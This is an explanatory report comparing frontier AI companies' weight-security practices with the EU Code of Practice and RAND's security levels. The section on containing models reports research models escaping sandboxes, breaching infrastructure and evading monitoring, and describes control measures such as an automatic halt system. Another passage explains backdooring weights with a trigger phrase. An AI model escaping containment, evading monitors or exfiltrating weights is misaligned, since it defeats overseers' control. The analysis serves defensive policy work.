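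The initial report must give the dates of the incident, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response, as far as the company knows them. The root cause analysis can come later. If a company discovers a theft on 3 March, its initial report is due by 8 March. If it sends the report that day and the incident is still unresolved, an update is due by 5 April. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June. It must keep the records for at least five years.

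The five-day reporting deadline leaves little time for an investigation, yet a thief can copy a terabyte in minutes, long before the report is due. The deadline also doesn't speed up detection. A company that checks its logs once a year could discover a theft 11 months late and still report it on time. But the initial report must include the date the incident began, so the AI Office would see the delay and could ask why the company's alerts had failed.

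## What frontier AI companies say they do

Only the AI Office receives full Model Reports, so everyone else must judge a company's protection of its weights by what the company publishes. Under the Code's final text, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces on the unofficial website *Code of Practice*, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports where necessary. The summary of a Model Report must describe the security measures at a high level, but companies may leave out sensitive details. A company can therefore have a control that doesn't appear in its public documents.

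### Who signed and who refused

In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the Code, plus xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Besides the best-known Western developers, the list includes IBM, Cohere and ServiceNow, as well as much smaller companies such as the French software firm LINAGORA. It does not include DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI, three of China's best-known developers.

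Probably well under 22 companies have promised to protect their weights in the way Appendix 4 describes. The European Commission says a company that neither has nor plans a model with systemic risk can choose whether to sign the Safety and Security chapter, and the public list doesn't show which of the smaller companies signed it.

Meta refused to sign the Code on 18 July 2025, eight days after it came out. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said in a statement reported by Euronews that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" and objected that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act (Kroet, 2025). Meta has therefore not promised any of the ten controls, although Article 55 still requires adequate cybersecurity for any Meta model with systemic risk.

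### OpenAI and Anthropic against the ten controls

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The framework also serves as the public summary that the Code requires. The headings of its security section closely follow those of Appendices 4.2 to 4.5, which makes it unusually easy to compare with the ten controls. At the end of July, two days before the Commission's power to fine providers took effect, OpenAI gave an account of how its work aligns with the Code. Daws (2026) reported on this account in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*.

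Anthropic's best-known account of its security is its May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections (AI Safety Level 3, a standard from the company's own safety policy), which predates the Code. The report's overview gives four security measures as examples. The table compares them with OpenAI's framework. An entry counts as detailed if OpenAI names mechanisms that an auditor could test.

| Control | OpenAI, May 2026 | Closest of Anthropic's four examples, May 2025 |
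|---|---|---|
| 4.2 (1) Register of copies | Not mentioned | None |
| 4.2 (2) Unmanaged devices | General terms: access controls and continuous monitoring | Control of the software on staff computers; limits on outgoing data |
| 4.2 (3) Encryption | General terms: encryption in storage and in transit, with no cipher, key length or place for the keys | None |
| 4.2 (4) Decryption only into memory | Not mentioned | None |
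| 4.2 (5) Confidential computing | Not mentioned | None |
| 4.2 (6) Physical access | General terms: access controls and inspections | None |
| 4.3 (1) Authorisation | Detailed: multi-factor authentication, approval by several people, logs and regular review | Approval by two people |
| 4.3 (2) Interface review | General terms: penetration tests and vulnerability scans of security controls | Management of changes to systems |
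| 4.3 (3) Hardened interfaces | General terms: a rate limit, with no figure | Limits on outgoing data |
| 4.3 (4) Number of people | Not mentioned | None |

"None" in Anthropic's column means only that none of the four examples fits the control. OpenAI's gaps are more informative because its framework is meant to describe how the company follows the Code, but OpenAI too calls its list of measures non-exhaustive.

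Secrecy explains some of OpenAI's omissions better than others. The number of people with direct access could help a thief plan an attack, so OpenAI has a good reason not to publish it. A thief would seem to gain less from learning that OpenAI keeps a register of copies. The company may have left that out for lack of space, since the whole security section is two pages long.

The Code asks companies to describe planned measures as well as those already in place. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for an imaginary developer by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes this rule beside the passages meant to satisfy it. OpenAI describes all its security measures in the present tense and labels none as planned, so a reader can't tell whether encryption, for example, already covers every checkpoint or only the finished models.

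OpenAI's public framework also doesn't specify which attackers its security must withstand, though the full version sent to the AI Office may. The public version mentions only keeping critical assets confidential, intact and available. METR's template shows that a company can be more specific in a few lines. The template's hypothetical developer must reach RAND's SL3 before developing a model with a 50% success rate on hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. METR warns that the template's measures may not be sufficient, so the threshold is an illustration rather than a recommendation.

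OpenAI's framework sorts models into three tiers of hacking ability but doesn't tie any tier to a level of protection for the weights. Such a link matters more now than in May, because OpenAI has since rated two of its GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Anyone who stole either model would get its hacking abilities without OpenAI's monitoring.

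The framework has further gaps. It covers models that OpenAI has released, but it covers models in internal use only "in some cases", when the risk comes from getting around oversight. A powerful research model that OpenAI never releases could therefore fall outside it. OpenAI also says it will not consider a six-monthly update of a Model Report necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. But security can get worse while a model stays the same, for example if a company moves its weights to a less secure data centre. In that case, OpenAI would update the report only if it concluded that the change had seriously weakened its case that the risks are acceptable.

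OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for following the Code, and its board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The framework doesn't explain how that board checks the security of weights held by other parts of the company.

OpenAI's public statements have become more specific. In an update for the February 2025 Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said it protected its training environments and most valuable research secrets with strict access controls, penetration tests and a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. The 2026 framework adds encryption of the weights, approval by several people, rate limits and physical inspections.

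Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and xAI have made the same promises to the AI Office about their unreleased weights. OpenAI's wording is not evidence of how far any of them has implemented those promises.

### Two people's approval and limits on outgoing data

Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security to protect weights from non-state attackers, broadly the same class of outside attackers that the Code's minimum covers. The most familiar of its four measures is two-party authorisation, which requires a second person to approve each sensitive action. An attacker then has to take over two accounts, or an insider has to find an accomplice.

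Requiring a second person to approve each request can greatly reduce the risk. With 20 authorised people and the yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 per person assumed earlier, the chance that at least one turns dishonest or loses control of an account is about 2%, but the chance that at least two do is only about 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. The real chance of two is higher because such events are not fully independent. The second person also has to read the request. If colleagues routinely approve each other's requests within seconds, an attacker may need only one account and a plausible explanation.

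Anthropic limits outgoing data with what it calls egress bandwidth controls. Like output caps, these rely on the weights being large. If Anthropic applies the limit at the edge of the network, it works whichever program a thief uses to read the weights, whereas a cap built into one interface doesn't restrict the others.

The protection this gives depends on the rate, which Anthropic's overview does not specify. At 1 megabyte a second, stealing a one-terabyte model takes about 12 days. At 10 kilobytes a second, it takes more than three years. Both would count as limits on outgoing data, and OpenAI's framework does not specify its rate limit either. Even the 12-day limit is useful if the security team notices the transfer on the first day, but it does little against a theft that goes unnoticed for two weeks.

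Anthropic's other two measures address earlier stages of an attack. Endpoint software control restricts which programs can run on staff computers, so an engineer who opens a malicious attachment is less likely to start the intruder's program. The intruder may still be able to misuse programs that the company allows. Change management requires staff to follow a set procedure when they alter a system, which makes it harder for someone who cannot open the weights to secretly add code to the program that can.

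The ASL-3 report is now 19 months old, and Anthropic wrote at the time that its first version would "almost certainly not be perfect". Anthropic's newer *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not provide a list of replacement controls. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, has four main parts covering recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance. The safety levels appear in an appendix of notes.

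The policy relies heavily on the risk reports and has sections on what Anthropic may redact from them and how outsiders review them. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a voluntary framework, so the company can change it without outside approval. But because Anthropic signed the Code, it is still answerable to the AI Office for the ten controls or justified substitutes.

### Containing the models themselves

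OpenAI's most detailed recent disclosures concern models escaping their test environments rather than outsiders stealing weights. The two problems overlap because an escaped model may also be able to reach stored weights, possibly including its own.

OpenAI has reason to concentrate on escapes. In October 2026, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described how the models that broke into Hugging Face had also compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure. The internal breach matters more for protecting weights, because developers are likely to keep checkpoints on their research networks.

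OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes changes the company has made. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI trains its models without live internet access and has teams of models try to break out of their test environments. The company monitors everything its most capable research models do. If one reaches the internet, the monitoring system alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work.

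Monitors did catch such a case in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it dealt with the problem. Because such a pause sets a company back against its rivals, it is better evidence that monitoring works than a general promise to monitor. The episode also shows that the first round of repairs after July left a configuration error in place.

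A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also stops the output of the most capable research models if Control Room itself becomes unavailable, so those models can't escape supervision by crashing it. Thirty-five seconds is quick for a model typing commands one at a time but slow compared with a file transfer. In that time, a 100-gigabit connection can carry about 440 gigabytes, which is most of the finished model in the example fleet once compressed to 500 gigabytes. Halting a model's output doesn't necessarily stop a transfer it has already started, so the network needs its own limit.

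These measures mainly address Appendix 4.4, which covers insider threats and calls for sandboxes around models. They provide little evidence about the ten controls on weights, because a company can monitor everything its research models do and still leave a checkpoint unencrypted.

### Confidential computing, from standard to practice

OpenAI's public framework and the four examples in Anthropic's overview do not include confidential computing. Vendors are further ahead, at least in what they have published. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing software, has released an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest that ties a model's weights to approved hardware.

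A shared standard could save work for developers and cloud companies, which otherwise have to agree case by case on which machines may open a model. It would also give auditors a single format to check. But Pogorelec points out that the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of signed proof from real chips. It can show that the software accepts and rejects the right files, but not that the system copes with thousands of processors running different versions of their built-in software, or with a genuine signing key that an attacker has extracted from a chip.

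### Outside reviews, audits and the regulator

Since 29 April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, has been able to request external reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the company's choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's published change log. That makes it harder for the company to pick a lenient reviewer. How useful a review is for the ten controls still depends on whether the reviewers have the skills and permission to examine security.

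OpenAI cites ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits as evidence of its security. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and certification shows that a company has a system for identifying and handling risks. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an accounting firm tests whether a company's stated controls worked over a period, typically several months. Both are more informative than the company's own statements because an auditor checks a sample of the company's records.

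Neither was designed for model weights. The company strongly influences which systems and controls an audit covers, so a clean result might apply to the servers that hold customers' data but not to the research cluster that holds the checkpoints. An auditor can also confirm that a company follows its access policy without assessing whether 500 people with access is too many. Companies usually show SOC 2 reports only to customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's framework discloses that audits and penetration tests took place but does not include their findings.

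OpenAI has also begun to let outside researchers work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first participants. They will work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. People on site can see much more than readers of a report, but these researchers' task is to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. They could do that without checking where the encryption keys are kept.

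*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses published documents to compare companies' practices with the safety and security measures in the Code's third draft. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the final safety and security chapter sets a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices". That judgement covers risk management as a whole, so a company could still be well ahead on a particular control, such as encryption. Comparing documents can establish what companies have promised, but not whether their controls work.

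The AI Office is the only outside body with a right to information about all ten controls at every signatory, and it has been sending companies formal questions since August. The Commission says it is assessing AI companies' recent security improvements, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Much still depends on the companies, however. The same article reports that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" but does not make it entirely clear how serious an incident must be, so OpenAI may not have been required to file one.

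Lawsuits may eventually reveal more. EconoTimes reports that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped test environments. Courts can order a company to hand over internal records, but the records in this case would more likely concern sandboxes than the storage of weights.

### Which controls an outsider can verify

Outsiders cannot confirm from OpenAI's and Anthropic's public documents that any of the ten controls is fully in place, though some can check parts of the controls.

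| Who checks | What they can examine | What it could show about the ten controls |
|---|---|---|
| Customers and independent security researchers | The public chat service and API | Whether that one interface has flaws or leaks data, which is part of 4.3 (2) and (3) |
| Hired auditors and penetration testers | Whatever systems the company includes | Potentially all ten, but the results normally stay private |
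| Resident assessors at OpenAI | Alignment, safeguards and monitoring | Little about any of the ten unless OpenAI widens their task |
| The AI Office | Model Reports and answers to its requests | All ten, mostly on the basis of the company's own evidence |

The register of copies is especially hard for an outside auditor to verify, because the auditor can scan only the storage systems the company knows about. No test can prove that there are no unlisted copies, though a leak can prove that the register or its safeguards failed.

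Physical security is easier to check. An inspector who is allowed into the building can count the locked doors between the street and the servers and ask for the records of the last sweep, but the public can't. The number of people with direct access is easier still to check, because an auditor can count them in an afternoon. A company could publish the result as a range, such as "fewer than 50", without naming anybody or giving a thief much useful information.

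Confidential computing is the most promising way to verify a company's controls remotely. Chips can produce a signed proof of the software they are running, which the company could pass on to customers or the AI Office. Anyone with the proof could check it against a published fingerprint of the approved software without seeing the weights. This check would mean little unless the company also let independent reviewers read that software. The proof would cover only the server that supplied it, and because forgeries were demonstrated in 2025, the checker would also need to know that the processor is in a guarded building. Publishing such proof would still give customers more to check than a company's statement that it protects its weights.

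## Protections that security engineers recommend and the Code does not list

A company could put all ten controls in place and still not reach SL3, because each of RAND's levels combines dozens of measures and the Code lists only some of them. RAND offers the levels as a way to compare a company's measures with the results experts would expect, not as a standard to pass or fail. The table gives the closest level for each control.

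| Control | Closest level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 (1) Register of copies | SL3 | SL2 tolerates untracked copies, but SL3 doesn't |
| 4.2 (2) Unmanaged devices | SL2 | SL2 keeps weights on servers and blocks or searches for copies that break the rules |
| 4.2 (3) Encryption | SL2 | SL1 asks for 128 bits, SL2 for 256 bits and a key management system |
| 4.2 (4) Decryption only into memory | SL2 | RAND has no separate rule, but SL2 requires encryption of all stored weights |
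| 4.2 (5) Confidential computing | SL4 | RAND first asks for it at SL4, "when available" |
| 4.2 (6) Physical access | SL2 and SL3 | Restricted entry belongs to SL2, sweeps for intruders and devices to SL3 |
| 4.3 (1) Authorisation | SL2 | SL2 limits access to relevant staff and removes permissions they no longer need |
| 4.3 (2) Interface review | SL3 | SL3 has the security team certify functions as hard to abuse |
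| 4.3 (3) Hardened interfaces | SL3 | SL3 bars even authorised users from reading the weights directly |
| 4.3 (4) Number of people | SL3 | SL2 lets in the whole relevant development team |

Four controls match SL2, four match SL3, one spans both, and confidential computing comes from SL4. The Code leaves out RAND's conditions for confidential computing, so a signatory can use it without meeting SL4's requirements for it. Irregular and Anthropic have published a whitepaper that gives more detail than RAND's report on how to design confidential computing systems.

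The table compares the kinds of measures, not how strictly a company applies them. For example, a limit of 500 people with direct access would count as the kind of measure RAND lists at SL3, although RAND's own limits are far lower. The rest of Appendix 4 also mixes measures from different security levels. It includes 802.1x, a method of checking devices before they join a network, which RAND introduces at SL3, and periodic integrity tests of staff, which resemble an SL4 measure.

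RAND warns that extra investment against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another, so one advanced control does not raise the security level of the whole system.

### A second person for sensitive changes

Appendix 4 never requires a second person's approval. RAND's SL3 requires two people to approve every update to sensitive code, which stops a single dishonest engineer, or an intruder using one hijacked account, from adding a line that copies the weights out. Under the Code, an automated scan could be the only check on such a line. SL3 also requires security staff to review sensitive actions before they go ahead.

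RAND says a company has to close three ways around the approval rule: a "force submit" feature that skips approval, direct access to the files behind the approval tool, and flaws in the tool itself. An attacker can invent an emergency to justify using "force submit", which is usually defended as a way to make emergency repairs.

The main drawback of these reviews is the time they take. If engineers make 40 changes a day to sensitive code and each review takes 15 minutes, reviewing takes 10 hours a day, more than one full-time job. The engineers also have to wait, and RAND accepts that security reviews may cause significant delays. Keeping the sensitive code short reduces both the reviewing and the waiting.

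### Machines reserved for weights

At SL3, a machine that holds weights or their keys must not run less secure programs or serve other organisations. Otherwise, an intruder can reach the weights by breaking into a less secure program. RAND warns that separation between programs on a shared machine can also fail, citing Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that can let one program read another's memory. It notes that researchers have repeatedly found similar flaws.

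Reserved machines sometimes stand idle. If demand for the model in the example fleet falls to 40% of capacity for eight hours each night, 1,200 of the 2,000 servers are free during that time. That is 9,600 server-hours a night, a fifth of the fleet's daily capacity. The company can use the idle servers for equally sensitive work, such as testing the same model, but not for ordinary computing jobs.

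Developers that rent servers also need a cloud network dedicated to sensitive data. RAND's example is AWS GovCloud, which Amazon built for US government work, so a European signatory would probably need a different service.

### Outside services and outside code

Under RAND's SL3, no third-party service has access to the weights. This protects a company from break-ins at its suppliers. RAND cites a breach at Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, that affected hundreds of Okta's customers. The Code requires explicit authorisation for software that accesses the weights, but a signatory could still authorise an outside monitoring or debugging service.

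Without such services, a company has to build its own tools or run outside tools on its own machines. It can still give outside evaluators access to the model through a hardened interface. SL4 makes the evaluators' work harder, because RAND would bar third parties from the protected site as well as from the weights. Evaluators could no longer work in an isolated room on the site, so the company would have to give them enough remote access to meet the Code's rules on evaluations.

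Outside code can be as dangerous as an outside service because it runs with the same access as the company's own program. In December 2022, an attacker planted a malicious package among the components installed automatically with a test version of PyTorch, a popular AI programming library. In March 2024, an engineer found a backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool, that could compromise remote logins to Linux servers. RAND cites both cases. The Code's interface review might catch planted code, but Appendices 4.2 and 4.3 don't require companies to use less outside code.

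Reducing outside code is difficult because AI software depends on so much of it. At SL4, only programs that have passed a thorough security review may run on devices with access to the weights. RAND expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict review, and that securing or replacing them would take a great deal of effort.

SL4 also requires software to meet level 3 of SLSA, a set of rules for proving how a supplier built a program. Level 3 makes it harder to tamper with the program during the build, but doesn't rule out malicious code in the original source. It also doesn't cover the other packages the program uses, which the company has to check separately.

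### Tampered hardware

A supplier, or someone who intercepts a delivery, can alter a server before it reaches the data centre. The Code calls for inspections to find unauthorised devices, but a server with a malicious chip or altered built-in software is still an authorised device. At SL3, RAND recommends that the company buy all equipment, down to keyboards, from suppliers it has reviewed. RAND also recommends that any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material be as secure as the company itself. It extends this scrutiny to air conditioning, and cites the attack on the US retailer Target as a warning about such systems when they are remotely accessible.

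At SL4, the company must also audit the source code of its hardware, and RAND calls network cards and GPUs a particularly large gap. Few developers could persuade a chip manufacturer to open its designs, and few other companies supply the most powerful chips. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* adds tests for counterfeit parts and signs of tampering, and extends the same duties to suppliers' own suppliers. Governments may be better placed to do some of this work. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* proposes that the US Department of Commerce map the supply chains of AI data centres and discourage buying components from China.

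### Weights that someone has altered

An attacker who can change the weights may not need to steal them to do harm. With some extra training, the attacker could teach a model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears, then put back the altered version, which customers would run without noticing.

The weight controls in Appendix 4.2 mainly address copying and unauthorised access, so they do little to stop an authorised engineer from altering the weights. Appendix 4.4 aims to reduce sabotage of a model's training and use, but the control it lists only checks training data for tampering. RAND's 2024 report also concentrates on theft. Its SL3 controls include comparing running software with a reference copy, and the report suggests that companies could extend this comparison to protect the rest of the system from alteration.

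A company can sign its model weights by having the training program compute and sign a fingerprint of each checkpoint when it saves the file. The fingerprint and signature are then checked before a server loads the weights. If fingerprinting runs as fast as encryption, checking a terabyte on 16 cores takes about half a minute. AES-GCM encryption already detects changes by anyone who lacks the data key, but someone who has it could alter the weights and encrypt them again, so different people should control the data key and the signing key.

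This method can't detect sabotage that happens before the training program saves the checkpoint. Every weight may change at each training step, so there is no correct copy to compare the checkpoint with. The company has to protect the training code and data instead.

### What SL4 and SL5 add

RAND's two highest security levels are for attackers who know of many software flaws that the manufacturers haven't discovered. Such flaws sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million each, according to RAND. The Code's minimum covers outside attackers with up to €1 million, who could buy a few of the cheaper ones, while a leading state may have dozens. RAND therefore recommends more independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail.

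| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent layers | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Security team | At least two dozen people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger | About 100 people or more | No new total, but a dedicated team searches for unknown flaws |
| Outside software | As little as possible near the weights | Only reviewed programs on devices with access | Only from extremely reliable sources, if not written in-house |
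| Hardware | From reviewed suppliers | Audited source code | Continuous vetting of suppliers by highly reliable sources |
| Conflicts with other goals | No general rule | The security team can veto product decisions | Staff may not break security rules even to repair a system that is down |

RAND's SL5 allows weights to be stored in two ways, one of which is on a completely isolated network. At most 50 gigabytes may leave this network each month, apart from weights that leave inside specialised hardware. That adds up to 600 gigabytes a year, enough for a compressed copy of a one-terabyte model, so the volume limit alone would not protect a model of that size. SL5 also requires several people to approve each removal and restricts the capacity of the storage devices.

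The other way is to keep the weights inside a tamperproof device that can run and fine-tune the model but cannot output them. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. RAND suggests that the enclosure meet level 6 of the US standard FIPS 140-3, but the standard has only four levels, so builders will need a different specification.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about these two levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The most controversial measures were those that would greatly reduce productivity and collaboration.

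### Work towards SL5 since 2025

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that companies can now use proven technology to build SL5 data centres for running trained models. The design uses data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components work as designed. These data centres have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so they would not suit a public chat service that changes every week. They are also not designed for training. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

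The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is working on a standard that also covers training. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists AI companies, data centre operators and chip providers among the group's participants. The group wants leading developers to be in a position by 2028 or 2029 to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. Its first draft, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, acknowledges contributions from security leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic, who do not necessarily endorse all of it.

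The draft assumes attackers comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. It puts the developer's research on a network with no outside connections. Within this network, "weight enclaves" hold the machines that need direct access to the weights and run only tested and signed code. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth should keep the weights in even if every other protection fails. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives.

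Each enclave has to fit in one facility, which could rule out training a model across several sites. The draft offers a speculative alternative in which sites exchange training updates once a day by physical delivery. If a training run normally shares updates every 10 seconds, this would cut exchanges from 8,640 a day to one. The Task Force does not know whether training could work this way, or whether encrypted long-distance connections could be made safe enough to use instead.

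Current chips also offer incomplete protection. Memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depends partly on the server's main processor, and existing chips cannot stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to extract data. New security features take years to develop, so AI companies have to ask for them while manufacturers are still designing the chips. It is also unclear whether private companies can vet staff thoroughly enough without government help.

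US government bodies are also working on standards. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft published in July, examines threats to AI data centres and gaps in their protection. The programme of a workshop that month (NIST, 2026) included talks on the SL5 draft, an SL3 standard from RAND and a security framework from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards. The SL3 standard could be the most useful of these for the Code, because it would address roughly the same attackers as the Code's minimum and give auditors something more definite to check.

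### Secrets that fit on a few pages

Even perfect protection of the weights would leave a developer's research methods exposed. According to RAND's 2026 study, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief who learned eight months' worth of improvements could train a comparable model with roughly half the computing power. The thief would still need data, chips and skilled staff, so stolen methods are less immediately useful than a stolen model, but they could also help with every later model.

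The Code's weight controls do little to protect algorithmic secrets. An output cap of 400 kilobytes an hour makes stealing a terabyte very slow, but it lets through about 130 pages of text in the first hour. A register of copies can't include what researchers remember, and an employee may say too much at a conference. The study identifies 44 ways to steal algorithmic secrets, and the experts consulted rated methods that exploit people as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers.

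The study mainly recommends compartmentalisation, or dividing information so that few people know the whole method. It proposes five levels of protection for secrets. These supplement suitable protection of the weights, which can reveal some of the methods used to create them. The first two levels are mostly good security habits. The third adds formal classification of information, a programme against insider threats and separate networks. The top two may require companies to shield rooms against electronic eavesdropping and restrict researchers' travel and communication.

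These measures would probably disrupt research more than equally strong protection of weights, because researchers need to discuss ideas far more often than they need to copy a model. It therefore makes sense that Appendix 4.2 doesn't apply the same controls to secrets, but a signatory that wants to keep others from reproducing a dangerous model needs a separate plan for protecting its secrets.

### Whether a minimum is enough

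The case against the Code's list is strongest for models that a state would try to steal. A company can implement all ten controls without auditing its chips, isolating its training network or having a second person approve changes to sensitive code. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) lists capable states among the threats to any data centre that trains leading models. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to make weaker attackers increasingly dangerous too, and proposes a US national programme to reach SL5.

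Defenders of the Code can reply that the list is only a minimum, and that a signatory whose Security Goal names hostile states has to do more. A uniform list at SL4 would also be out of proportion for smaller companies. In a company with 300 employees, the security team RAND describes for SL3 would make up 8% of the staff, and the team for SL4 would make up a third. Even a large developer would lose research time to isolated networks and slow approvals, and it would gain little if its model is not worth a state's effort to steal.

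This is a good reason not to require SL4 of everyone, but without that requirement, security depends on companies setting the right goal. Suppose two signatories have equally capable models. One expects attacks from hostile states and builds an isolated network. The other lists only criminals and insiders as threats, keeps its ordinary network and releases its next model sooner. Both can meet their own goals, but the company with the lower goal gains a commercial advantage. RAND warned in 2024 that flexible frameworks can lead organisations to "wildly different conceptions" of what robust security requires.

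The Code limits a company's freedom to choose a low security goal. Measure 6.1 requires signatories to consider at least the current and expected capabilities of their models when setting this goal. Commitment 6 also requires the risks from theft to be acceptable, and a company may not continue developing or using a model whose risks are unacceptable. A signatory with a model that could help design weapons would therefore struggle to explain why no state would want to steal it. But signatories also write the criteria for acceptable risk, so the AI Office has to challenge both the criteria and the goal if they are too lenient.

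The AI Office would have to act early. Measure 6.2 lets companies phase in protection as their models improve, which works for a register of copies but not for a shielded building or a new type of chip. The SL5 Task Force warns that companies have to plan such things years ahead. The AI Office can see the need coming because the Code requires signatories to estimate in their frameworks when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have now. If a company forecasts such a model for 2028 and its Security Goal still names only criminals and insiders, the AI Office should ask in 2026 why the company doesn't expect a state to try to steal the model.
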